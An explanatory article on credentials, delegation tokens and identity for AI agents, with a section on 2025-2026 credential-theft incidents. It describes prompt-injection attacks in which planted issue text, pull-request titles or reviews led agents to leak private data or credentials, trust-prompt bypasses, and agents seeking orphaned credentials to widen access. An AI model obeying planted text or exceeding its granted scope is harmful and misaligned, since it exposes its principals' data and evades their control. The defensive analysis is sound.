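# Identity and delegated authority for AI agents: credentials, permissions and multi-factor identity

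## What an AI agent's identity and authority consist of

An AI agent is a program, driven by an AI model, that takes actions through tools, websites or programming interfaces. Agents now edit code in shared repositories and place orders with shops on behalf of a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. The website, interface or system that decides whether to accept an agent's request is called the service. To get a request accepted, an agent normally presents a credential, which is anything that lets its holder prove an identity or a permission, such as a key or certificate. Most credentials in use today are based on designs for people or for programs that do the same thing every time they run. Agents are neither, and nobody has yet settled which credentials they should use instead.

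For example, a traveller named Ruth has a conference in Lisbon in May and tells an agent to book her a return flight for under 400 euros and a hotel near the venue. The agent finds a fare and sends a booking request to the airline.

### Who is asking, with what proof, and for what

The airline has to determine who is making the request (identification), whether the requester can prove it (authentication), and what the requester may do (authorisation). It is easy to establish one of these and mistakenly assume the others.

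Identification needs only a name. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to one entity in a given context and never to any other. An airline could identify an agent as "trip-agent-7" if it gives that label to nothing else. But anyone can type "trip-agent-7" into a form, so the airline also needs authentication, in which the requester proves that it controls something the airline already associates with the name. Authorisation is the decision to grant access. A passport identifies and authenticates a traveller, but she also needs a ticket to board.

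When an agent acts for a user, both the agent and the user must be authenticated. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, separates proof that the agent software is genuine from proof of the user's identity, and adds that somebody must also record the user's intention to grant particular permissions. The standard terms don't fit this arrangement well. The NIST (2025) guidelines, finalised in July 2025, restrict the word "subject" to natural persons, and their glossary defines authentication in terms of a "subscriber", meaning an individual enrolled with an identity service.

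### Signatures, tokens and expiry

Much of the proof rests on public-key signatures. The agent's software generates a linked pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and gives the public one to anybody who asks. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message such as "book seat 14C on the 9:40 flight", and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the message. If even one character changes, the check fails. A signature does not hide the message, and NIST notes that it does not protect against replay. Someone who copies the signed message can send it again, and Ruth may end up with two seats. Designers therefore have the software sign a timestamp or a one-off number along with the message. The airline must also learn whose public key it has. It can do so from a certificate, a document in which an authority the airline already trusts signs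 the pairing of a name with a public key.

A token represents a permission that somebody has already granted. In OAuth, the framework behind many of the "allow this app to use your account" screens, Ruth approves a request on a page that the airline's authorisation server controls, and the server issues the agent a token to attach to its later requests. The agent never receives Ruth's password. Many tokens follow *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, an internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Such a token is a list of named fields, usually with a signature. The fields include "iss" for the issuer, "sub" for the subject whose permission it is, "aud" for the service that should accept it, and "exp" for the time it expires. The scope of a credential is the set of actions, resources and times that it permits. OAuth tokens also have a field named "scope", but it holds only part of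 this, as a string of words like "flights:book" whose meanings each authorisation server defines. That field can't express Ruth's 400-euro ceiling unless the airline has defined a word for it.

Expiry limits how long a leaked or forgotten token stays dangerous. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, recommend a lifetime of an hour or less. They also specify different errors for an expired token and for insufficient scope. If the token has expired, the agent may fetch a new one and retry. If the scope is insufficient, the agent has reached the limit of what Ruth allowed and ought to go back to her. It may not do so, however. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent security, warns that agents may search for orphaned credentials to widen their own access. An agent can also do a lot within an hour. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction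 into hundreds of calls within seconds, and suggests capping the number of operations a credential allows rather than relying on expiry alone. Other tasks run for days, longer than the lifetime of any token that a carefully configured server would issue at the start.

All this leaves open what happens if a thief gets the token during its hour. With a bearer token the thief simply uses it, because a bearer token works for whoever holds it, from any machine. NIST points out that such tokens prove no identity at all, and that people leave them in configuration files and logs. A key-bound token is useless without a private key that the legitimate holder keeps. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out one way to build it:

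1. The agent's software creates a key pair and, when it requests a token, signs that request.
2. The authorisation server ties the token it issues to the public key.
3. For every later request the software makes a fresh signature over the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token.
4. The service compares the key behind the signature with the key tied to the token, and refuses the request if they differ.

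A thief who copies the token out of a log now also needs the client's key to use it. The scheme has gaps, which its designers acknowledge. The signature covers the address of the booking page but not the body of the request, which would normally contain the passenger and price, so those details depend on the encryption of the connection. An attacker who can run code inside the client can also use the key without copying it, a case that Fett and colleagues put out of scope. Agents are exposed to an easier version of that attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it in order to steer what the agent does. Suppose a hotel review includes an instruction for agents to reserve a particular airport transfer as well. An agent that follows it will sign the request with its own key, so every check on the token will pass.

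### Acting as Ruth and acting for Ruth

The airline's log could record the same booking in either of these ways (both lines are made up, with field names from the OAuth standards):

```
09:12:31  POST /bookings  sub=ruth@example.com                     OK
09:12:31  POST /bookings  sub=ruth@example.com  act=trip-agent-7   OK
```

The upper line results from impersonation. The agent used Ruth's own credential, so the record shows only Ruth. The lower line results from delegation, in which the agent has limited authority under its own name and the record shows both the agent and its principal. "act" is short for "actor". *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines the two terms along these lines and describes how to exchange one token for another that can name both parties. It also notes that impersonation can be narrow. For example, a server can issue a token that identifies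 only Ruth and can be used only once, within one minute. Impersonation and excessive permission are therefore separate faults, though in practice they tend to occur together, typically because someone pasted a password into a chat window.

Suppose the ticket is for the wrong week. The airline cannot tell from the upper line whether Ruth made a mistake, the agent misread her, or a stranger had her password. The lower line identifies the agent, so Ruth or the airline can revoke that agent's access without changing her own login, but it doesn't prove that she wanted that flight. A mandate, which is a statement signed by the principal that sets out what an agent may do and until when, would be better evidence of that, because Ruth would sign it herself, whereas the airline's server signs an ordinary token.

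Impersonation seems to be the common case at present. South reports that services often log an agent's calls exactly as they log the user's, and singles out agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing, because they bypass the programming interfaces where delegation tokens would normally apply. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. The exact figures deserve some caution because they come from an industry survey, but the overall pattern agrees with what NIST describes.

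Ruth's agent might also pass the hotel search to a second agent that specialises in hotels. The sequence of grants, from Ruth to her agent to the hotel agent, is called a delegation chain. Each grant should permit no more than the one before it, and the hotel needs a way to check that.

### Why agents fit badly

Identity systems for people assume that each person has one body and will still exist next week. Identity systems for fixed software assume that its behaviour stays the same, so an operator who has inspected a payroll script has a fair idea of what it will do next month. South adds that agents receive instructions differently. A click on "buy" is a clear signal that a service can record, whereas an agent has to work out what its principal has authorised from a loosely worded message or a forwarded email thread.

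An agent is also easy to copy. Ruth's agent consists of model weights (the numbers that training produced), a system prompt (its standing instructions) and some credentials. All of these are files, and if someone copies them to a second machine, the airline cannot tell the two agents apart. One remedy is secure hardware, a chip or protected processor area that creates keys and signs with them without releasing them, so that copying the software does not copy the key. The airline may then want attestation, which is signed evidence about the hardware or software in which a key or program resides. The strength of that evidence varies a good deal between devices. Secure hardware also does not prevent a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many false identities. An operator could buy more hardware, start a thousand agents, register each under a different name and have them all praise the same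 hotel.

Besides being copied, an agent may retain nothing of its earlier work after a restart, unless somebody has given it a memory. Its operator can also replace the model or rewrite the prompt overnight. Many agents exist for a single task; Ruth's might run for four minutes and never again. This raises the question of whether such an agent needs a name of its own. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper issued for public comment, includes almost the same question, and another about whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries.

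Some of the difficulty comes from using the word "agent" for several different things. Otsuka and colleagues separate the model, the configured agent, the workload (the particular running process) and the delegated permission. In Ruth's case, the model may be one that a million other people use; the configuration is the travel company's prompt and tools; the workload is a process that began at 9:10 on some server; and the permission is hers. A credential for one of these is poor evidence about the others. A workload certificate can show that a trusted process is connecting, but it doesn't guarantee what that process will do next.

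Their comparison of human and AI identity has four dimensions:

| Dimension | Human | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | A living body | Weights, architecture, system prompt and credentials, all open to change |
| Persistence | Continuous over time and across settings | The model continues; the working context resets often |
| Verifiability | Face, fingerprint or iris gives a stable check at a given moment | No stable behaviour to check; the same input can produce different outputs, and the configuration can change after enrolment |
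| Legal standing | Rights and duties of the person's own | No legal personhood; identity derives from a principal |

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that designers must start from first principles because human identity systems cannot be extended to AI agents. NIST takes nearly the opposite view, that the problems are mostly old and existing standards are the right foundation.

The table supports the first-principles conclusion less well than it may appear. Three of its four rows would look much the same for a payroll script, which also has no body, resets when it restarts and cannot stand trial, yet engineers have given scripts workable credentials for years. Agents differ from older software in the verifiability row, but that row compares unlike things. A fingerprint confirms that the same person is present but not what they will do next, so an employee whom a fraudster has deceived still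 passes every biometric check. The advantages of human employees are that a fraudster has to deceive them one by one and that a court can hold them responsible afterwards. For an agent, a principal has to be held responsible instead, which is a strong reason to keep the principal's name in the log. Otsuka and colleagues are still right that a check at enrolment goes out of date much faster for an agent, because its prompt can change within hours.

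### Three meanings of "persistent identity"

Proposals for agents often include a persistent identity, which can mean a lasting identifier, a lasting key or lasting behaviour. An agent can easily keep one of these without the others.

A lasting identifier is a name that stays the same when the agent's key changes. If the travel company replaces trip-agent-7's key every month, as is good practice, the agent keeps its name and behaves as before. The airline needs a trustworthy record linking each new key to that name, and whoever keeps the record can reassign the name to something else.

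A lasting key gives firmer proof, since the agent signs with the same private key in May and in November. But a key can be lost along with the device that holds it, so some designs spread the identity over several factors. A factor is one independent means of confirming an identity, such as a device key, a witness or a record of past behaviour. In an identity constellation, several factors support one another and none is indispensable. A quorum is the minimum number of factors that must agree. If the quorum were two out of three, Ruth's agent could lose its device key and recover its name using the other two factors.

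Ruth probably cares about how the agent behaves over time, which neither its name nor its key guarantees. The travel company can replace the model behind trip-agent-7 without changing any credentials. A successful prompt injection can change the agent's behaviour for ten minutes while its name and key stay the same. Conversely, the same model and prompt under a new name would behave much as before, but the airline would not recognise the agent.

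Otsuka and colleagues treat identity as the match between what an agent declares itself to be and what others observe it doing, with a confidence score that rises or falls as evidence accumulates. This is hard to reconcile with their statement, earlier in the same report, that an agent's behaviour cannot serve as an identity signal because the same prompt may lead to different actions. Perhaps a long record of behaviour could support a judgement that a single action can't. They propose the score but report no measurements of it.

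## Stolen and over-broad credentials: incidents of 2025 and 2026

Most of the public evidence about what goes wrong with borrowed credentials comes from software development. Coding agents run on developers' own machines and accounts, and security companies investigate attacks on software projects and publish the details. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, collected five incidents from 2025 and 2026 and identified four classes of failure in them:

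- Any program on the machine can read a credential, which then works from anywhere.
- Safeguards run inside the agent, so text that misleads the agent can also disable them.
- A credential has over-broad scope: it permits far more than the task needs and lasts far longer.
- Attribution is missing, because the service cannot tell the agent from its principal and no record ties an action to the person who authorised it.

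Ganesan chose incidents that illustrate distinct mechanisms, in a paper that proposes a remedy (keys in secure hardware and permissions that a person signs), so the selection can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. The GitHub MCP and "Comment and Control" cases are demonstrations by researchers, and the published accounts report no victims. The Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks were real, large-scale thefts, but they would have worked nearly as well on machines with no AI agent.

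### Over-broad scope

GitHub is a website where developers keep code in repositories, some public and some private. On a public repository, anyone can file a bug report (an "issue") or propose a code change (a "pull request"). Agents often reach GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A program called an MCP server makes the requests for the agent with the user's credential.

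In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. In the public repository, they filed an issue containing instructions for agents. Then they asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, opened the private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the demo user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. By default, the software asks the user to confirm each such step, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

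The agent used the token it had, so no credential was stolen and GitHub received only valid requests. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* traces the leak to the server working on the user's account, which gave the agent access to all the private repositories when it was asked about a public one. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the software developer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". With a token for the game repository alone, the agent would have had no private data to leak.

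Invariant Labs objects that fixed token permissions often limit what an agent can usefully do. It recommends limiting the agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. The objection has some merit, since few people will create a new token for every task. But the one-repository rule also gives the agent a narrow scope. The only difference is that the software sets this scope when the session starts, while the user sets a token's scope when creating it.

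GitHub (2025) later added a check for credentials in the data passing between agents and public repositories. It would catch an agent that had pasted a key into a pull request, but it would not have caught this one, because it doesn't detect private information such as a salary.

### Safeguards inside the agent

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack he named "Comment and Control", developed with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. Many projects run agents automatically on GitHub's build machines, for example to review each pull request for security flaws. The agent needs credentials to call its model and post comments. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan's team extracted credentials from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub by planting instructions in text that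 the agents had to read.

Ganesan describes this as one crafted pull-request title that hijacked several agents. In fact each agent had its own point of entry, and VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* lists what each one exposed:

| Agent | Where the planted text was | Credentials exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull-request title | Key for Anthropic's models; the repository's GitHub token |
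| Gemini CLI Action | Issue and its comments | Key for Google's models |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | GitHub token; several Copilot tokens |

The agents published the credentials on GitHub, in comments or code changes, so an attacker would not have needed their own server. The Claude and Gemini agents started work without anyone's approval, while Copilot started only after somebody had assigned it the issue.

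All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the problem critical, paid Guan's team $100 and blocked one of the commands available to the agent. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to its agent's standing instructions. GitHub paid $500 and classed the problem as a known limitation of the architecture. Guan argues that neither Anthropic's nor Google's fix addresses the cause, which is that the agent still has powerful tools and live credentials in the same place as text from strangers. That seems right, especially for Google's fix, because the new warnings are just more text for the model to weigh against the attacker's text. But Guan did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so his view that the attack still works there in principle is a judgement rather than a test result.

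Ganesan's purest example of this class is a group of exploits from 2025 and 2026 against coding agents. In some of them, a settings file inside a downloaded project bypassed the prompt that asks the user whether to trust the project, so whoever wrote the untrusted code could in effect approve it for the user.

### Credentials that any program on the machine can read

JavaScript developers download much of their code from npm, a public registry of software packages. Installing a package can run a script with all the permissions of the person who installed it. If that person keeps credentials in ordinary files, the script can read them.

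Nx is a build tool on npm with about six million installs a week, and on 26 August 2025 attackers published poisoned versions of it. Strumpflohner (2025), in *S1ngularity*, gives the project's own account of how they managed it:

1. A flaw in an automated check on pull requests let an outsider run commands with the project's permissions.
2. Those permissions included writing to the repository. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023, but older ones such as Nx kept the earlier setting.
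3. With write access, the attackers altered the release process so that it gave up the project's npm publishing token.
4. They used the token to publish their own versions directly, without going through the release process again.

The fake versions lacked the signature that Nx's release process normally attaches, which is how the team recognised them, but npm accepts unsigned packages. Strumpflohner writes that the malicious packages were active for four hours. The security advisory, which CIRCL (2025) reproduces, gives about the same time for the main packages, but it shows that two smaller ones were not removed until 6:20 the next morning, nearly twelve hours after their release.

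The poisoned packages searched each machine for GitHub and npm tokens, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and posted what they found in a new public repository on the victim's own GitHub account. Ganesan reports that 2,349 credentials were stolen from 1,079 developer machines. Those numbers come from GitGuardian (2025), a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, but it counted 1,079 repositories, not machines. About half of the 2,349 distinct credentials it found in them still worked. Some victims ran the package several times and got a repository for each run. Even so, there were probably more than 1,079 victims, since *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, reports more than 1,700.

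GitHub took the repositories down quickly, but this did not disable the tokens in them. Wiz found that almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after the takedown, and almost 80% the following evening. The share fell to roughly 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Before then, the attackers used working tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories and GitGuardian counted 10,767, and neither company explains the difference. GitGuardian found another 82,901 credentials in them, 11,168 of which worked. The follow-up attack therefore exposed far more than the original theft, and prompt revocation would have prevented much of it.

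The attackers' script also looked for AI coding tools on the victim's machine and told them to search the disk for sensitive files and list them, with the tools' permission prompts switched off. This did not help the attackers much. GitGuardian found that only 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the requested list. Wiz reports that Claude refused in almost a quarter of cases, while other attempts failed for reasons such as an account without credit. The files that the AI tools picked out contained fewer than 100 distinct working credentials. The safeguard inside the agent gave some protection, but it worked too rarely to rely on.

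The Shai-Hulud worm carried out the same kind of theft but also spread automatically. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a first wave that compromised over 500 packages in September 2025. The worm collected GitHub tokens and keys for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. It then logged in to npm as the victim and published infected versions of the victim's other packages, which spread the worm to their users.

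A second wave of the worm yielded unusually detailed data on the credentials stored on developers' machines. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian rescanned the data the worm had taken from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 distinct credentials. At least 3,760 of them still worked, and each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine. About 59% of the machines were automated build machines rather than personal laptops. The report says about 30% of the machines held more than ten credentials, but the breakdown on GitGuardian's website gives 44%, which matches the counts given there.

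A third wave began on 4 August 2026. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) counts over 400 compromised packages. The security company Aikido found at least 868, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. The 1,300 in that headline is the number of package versions, not packages.

According to Ganesan, the root cause of the worm's spread was long-lived publishing tokens that work from any machine. Elastic Security Labs found that in the August wave, the worm could republish packages only with an npm token that had write permission and could publish without two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) had already announced a maximum lifetime of 90 days for npm tokens, which previously had no limit, and the end of an older type of token. But a 90-day limit does not stop a worm that uses a token as soon as it finds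 one.

Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that the August wave began when the attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account, rather than with a stolen npm token. The attacker changed the source code, and the project's own release process then built and published the malicious versions. After its own incident, Nx gave up npm tokens, and npm now recognises Nx's release process directly. That change alone would not have stopped an attack like the one in August, because the malicious code went out through the project's genuine release process. Nx also requires a person to approve every release with a second factor. That approval might have stopped such an attack if the person had reviewed the code changes.

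### Missing attribution

Missing attribution helps an attacker go unnoticed and complicates the investigation afterwards, but Ganesan does not list it among the root causes of the five incidents. Elastic Security Labs found that the August worm made its changes to repositories under the author name "claude", with a bland message about updating the configuration. Whoever makes a code change can set its author name freely. In a project where Claude writes code, a maintainer who skimmed the history would have had little reason to look closely at such an entry.

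In the Nx case the attackers used victims' own tokens, so GitHub carried out the attackers' requests as if the victims had made them. Wiz contacted more than 50 affected organisations, and the vast majority said they had not known they were affected, partly because the stolen data often sat in employees' personal accounts, which their employers did not log. Delegation would not have solved this, because a thief who can use a delegation token still appears under both of the names in it.

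Most of the incidents fall into more than one class:

| Incident | Readable by any local program | Safeguards inside the agent | Over-broad scope | Missing attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP demonstration | No | Contributed | Main cause | Contributed |
| Comment and Control | Main cause | Contributed | Contributed | No |
| Coding-agent exploits | Contributed | Main cause | Unclear | No |
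| Nx | Main cause | Minor | Contributed | Contributed |
| Shai-Hulud | Main cause | No | Contributed | Contributed |

An agent can also cause trouble without stolen credentials. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

### How common these conditions are

Ganesan cites two measurements to support the incidents, both from companies that sell remedies. One comes from Astrix Security's study of MCP servers. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that 88% of servers require credentials, 53% rely on static ones (API keys or personal access tokens, which last a long time and people rarely replace) and only 8.5% use OAuth. Astrix released a free tool for the problem on the same day as the study, and it sells a larger product.

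Skverer's team searched GitHub for MCP servers and downloaded the README file, the introductory page of instructions, from 5,205 repositories. A language model then read the files and sorted the servers into categories. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages seem to be based on roughly 3,600 servers, not the 5,205 that Ganesan's summary implies. The search also favoured projects with many GitHub stars. Skverer thinks this makes the results conservative, which is plausible if popular projects are better built, but nobody has checked.

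Another 26.4% of servers mentioned credentials whose type the model could not identify. This share and the static and OAuth shares add up to 88%, so all three are shares of the whole sample. Among servers that need a credential, about 60% use static ones, 10% use OAuth and 30% use an unidentified type. Static credentials would still be the majority even if every server in the last group used OAuth, so that part of the finding is fairly safe.

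Skverer found that 79% of the API keys reach the server through environment variables, which are settings that the user supplies when the program starts. Any program running as the same user can often read them, but they are not in the published code. Astrix's press release, *Astrix Researchers Uncover Credential Risk in the Majority of MCP Servers* (Katz, 2025), therefore overstates the finding when it says that most servers rely on "hard-coded" credentials, meaning ones written into the code. The study can't show how many people use each server, what the keys permit or whether anybody has stolen one. The servers' developers are not wholly to blame for the low OAuth figure. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), MCP added OAuth in March 2025, but many of the services people want to connect do not support it.

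For the other measurement, an annual count of credentials on public GitHub, GitGuardian found 28.65 million new ones in code published during 2025, up 34% on the year before. Code changes rose by 43% over the same period, so leaks per change fell slightly. Credentials for AI services rose by 81%, to about 1.28 million. Some of that growth may come from better detection, because GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services during the year and can now identify the provider of keys it would previously have classed as generic.

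GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct credentials in MCP configuration files, which tell an agent's software which servers to start and how. It partly blames the official setup guides, some of which show users how to put a key straight into the file. It confirmed that 2,117 of the credentials, or 8.8%, worked when it found them. More may have worked, since the company has no automatic test for many kinds of credential. MCP files are a new source of leaked credentials but so far a small one, accounting for less than a thousandth of the year's total.

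GitGuardian also looked at code changes that people made with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Over the year, 3.2% of them leaked a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. The monthly figures are hard to reconcile with the 3.2% average, because they peak in August at 31 leaks per 1,000 changes, which is below it. The exact size of the gap in mid-2025 is therefore unclear, but by December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people working alone.

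The count covers only keys that were published, and a published key may never have been used by anyone. The count also doesn't show whether a key belonged to an agent, or whether an agent or a person published it. The scan of machines infected by Shai-Hulud is closer to the situation of a working agent, which can read the files on the machine where it runs, but every machine in that sample had installed a poisoned package. GitGuardian's most useful figure for judging whether permissions last too long may come from its January 2026 retest of credentials that it had found working on public GitHub in 2022, more than 64% of which still worked.

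## Delegation tokens that name both the person and the agent

The credentials that attackers collected in 2025 and 2026 mostly belonged to people or whole projects, so a service could learn nothing about any agent from them. The usual proposal is to replace them with delegation tokens. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) designed a token that builds on the login systems many websites already use. It should let a service verify that a requester is an AI agent, which person it acts for and what that person has allowed. Tobin South also edited the OpenID Foundation white paper published nine months later.

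### Three tokens for one booking

The design extends OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. The company that runs the account, such as Google, is the OpenID provider. If Ruth's airline accepted these tokens, she would authorise trip-agent-7 like this:

1. Ruth logs in to her provider, which issues an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
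2. She registers the agent with the provider. If she created the agent through a vendor's app, the vendor can do this in the background.
3. She issues a delegation token that authorises the agent to act for her.

| Token | Contents | Signer |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Ruth's identity, as in an ordinary login | OpenID provider |
| Agent-ID token | A unique identifier; optionally the agent's documentation, capabilities and limitations | OpenID provider |
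| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, such as hashes; the scope; an expiry time or an address for checking revocation; optionally the agent's goal and an address for logs | Ruth |

When the agent asks for a seat, the airline checks the delegation token's signature and expiry. It confirms with the provider that the token refers to a valid ID token for Ruth and a properly issued one for the agent, then compares the request with the scope. An agent that swapped in somebody else's ID token would fail because the hash would no longer match.

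The optional details about the agent can matter. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a video assessment that the text-only agent can't process. The agent adds a standard warning that it did not use all the information, but the doctor overlooks the warning. If the agent's token had listed the limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

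The paper is inconsistent about who issues the delegation token. In the main text, the user signs it, to prevent forgery and to ensure that the user knowingly granted the permissions. In an appendix, the OpenID provider issues it. The difference would matter in a dispute, because Ruth's signature is better evidence of what she approved. But to sign, she needs a private key and a safe place to keep it, which proposals for human-signed mandates are meant to provide.

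South and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Ruth may have to sign in separately for each service the agent uses, much as people do when they set up a new email program. The agent could skip this by presenting the delegation token directly, but the service would then have less assurance that the token is still current. The provider can also see which services the agent visits and build a profile of Ruth. Giving the agent a different pseudonym at each service would reduce the tracking but make the system more complicated.

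One alternative is the verifiable credential, a signed statement that the agent can present without going through a central provider. The agent can also choose to disclose only the necessary parts. South and colleagues think this protects privacy better, but there is less ready-made software for renewing and revoking such credentials. They report no implementation or test of either version.

### From plain language to permissions

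A delegation token's usefulness depends on the limits written into it, and people tend to state limits loosely. South and colleagues distinguish the tasks an agent may perform, such as drafting a financial report, from the resources it may use, such as files and databases. They recommend enforcing limits on resources. Ordinary software can check whether a file is on a list, but it can't easily tell whether an action is part of "drafting a report".

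They suggest that a language model translate the user's words into rules, which ordinary software then enforces. In their example:

1. A user allows the agent to read and write in the directories about "projectAlpha" but not in the financial folders.
2. The model lists the projectAlpha directories and adds a rule that denies access to "financials2023".
3. The user reviews the rules, corrects them if necessary and approves them.

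A reviewer could miss that the user excluded all financial folders in this example, while the rule names only one. Suppose a colleague creates "financials2024" next month. The new folder stays closed if the policy allows access only to listed directories. But if the policy allows access to the whole project except the denied folder, the agent can read the new one, although nobody decided that it should.

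South and colleagues recognise this kind of drift. They also expect reviewers to overlook translation errors, especially in long policies, and warn that prompt injection could lead the translating model to write broader rules than the user wanted. They leave testing the translations to future work, so they don't report how often a model gets them right.

They propose a similar procedure for passing limits to another agent. A project-management agent asks an accounting agent for data and describes its own limits in plain language. The accounting agent replies with a structured interpretation of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. Either the user or the project-management agent then approves the interpretation. If the project-management agent approves it, one language model has checked another's output and no person has reviewed it.

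### Exchanging one token for another

The OAuth token exchange standard already provides a way to obtain a token with both names in it. Jones and colleagues set out the procedure, which in Ruth's case would go as follows:

1. The agent sends the authorisation server a "subject token" for Ruth and an "actor token" for itself. It also states where it wants to use the new token and what scope it wants.
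2. The server validates both tokens. Ruth's may contain a "may_act" field that names who is allowed to act for her, and the server can compare this with the actor token.
3. The server applies its own policy and either refuses or issues a new token. If the scope differs from what the agent requested, the server must tell it so.
4. The agent presents the new token to the service.

The server should also authenticate the software that makes the request. The standard lets operators skip this check, but then anyone who steals a token can exchange it for other tokens.

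When trip-agent-7 passes the hotel search to the hotel agent, it might send along a token like this one (names and values are made up):

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://hotel-agent.example.com",
  "sub": "ruth@example.com",
  "scope": "rooms:search rooms:book",
  "exp": 1772359200,
  "act": { "sub": "trip-agent-7" }
}
```

A hotel would not accept this token, because the "aud" field names the hotel agent as its intended recipient. The hotel agent therefore exchanges it for another:

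```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://hotel.example.com",
  "sub": "ruth@example.com",
  "scope": "rooms:search",
  "exp": 1772357400,
  "act": {
    "sub": "hotel-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "trip-agent-7" }
  }
}
```

Ruth is still the subject. The outer "act" field names the current actor, and the one nested inside it names the previous agent. The new token permits only searching and expires half an hour earlier.

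The hotel can see that trip-agent-7 was involved, but it isn't allowed to base its decision on that. Jones and colleagues specify that earlier actors are "informational only" and that a service must consider only the current actor and the token's top-level fields. If the hotel learns that an attacker controls trip-agent-7, the standard doesn't let it refuse the request for that reason, so it has to rely on the authorisation server to have refused the exchange. This is reasonable if one server handles every exchange and is notified of every compromised agent, but less so if the chain crosses several companies.

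The standard also lets the server decide whether to name both parties and whether to make the new token narrower than the old one. In the example, the hotel agent received a token that included booking and asked for a narrower one. It could have asked for booking as well, and only the server's policy could have prevented this. Trip-agent-7 would have done better to obtain a search-only token first and pass that to the hotel agent.

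*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for extending or validating a chain over several exchanges, so each company must invent its own. The draft proposes six sets of rules. In three of them the authorisation server attests to the chain. In the other three each agent also signs its own step, which gives an auditor evidence that doesn't depend on the server alone.

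### Absent users and shared agents

OAuth's designers meant access to continue after the user goes offline, so Ruth does not have to stay at her screen. But someone has to know at the start which permissions to ask her for, and an agent may discover days later that it needs one nobody foresaw. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation describes an agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee's equipment and accounts, then comes across a signing bonus above the permitted limit.

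The OpenID standard Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) covers this case. The approval request goes to the responsible person's device, and the agent can do other work until the answer arrives. South considers existing OAuth methods adequate for an agent that uses several tools within one company while its user is present, but work that crosses company boundaries or continues long after the user has left is harder.

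Ruth should also know which agent she is approving. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed that the authorisation request identify the agent and that the agent then authenticate itself to receive the token. The draft expired in February 2026, and the IETF no longer lists it as active.

A token with one "sub" field works poorly when an agent acts for a group. In one of South's examples, a chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The officer is allowed to see everyone's salary, so the agent is too, and it can post salaries in the channel for all members to read. This can happen even though the token correctly names the officer and the agent. The safe scope would cover only what every member of the channel is allowed to see, and South knows of no standard way to express that.

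### Checking the whole chain

Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, would have the service examine every grant in the chain. The proposal adds a "delegation_chain" field with one entry per grant. Each entry names its issuer, the party that gives the permission and the party that receives it, and states the time and scope. Without the issuers, Ruth's chain would be:

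```
ruth          ->  trip-agent-7   09:10   rooms:search rooms:book
trip-agent-7  ->  hotel-agent    09:14   rooms:search
```

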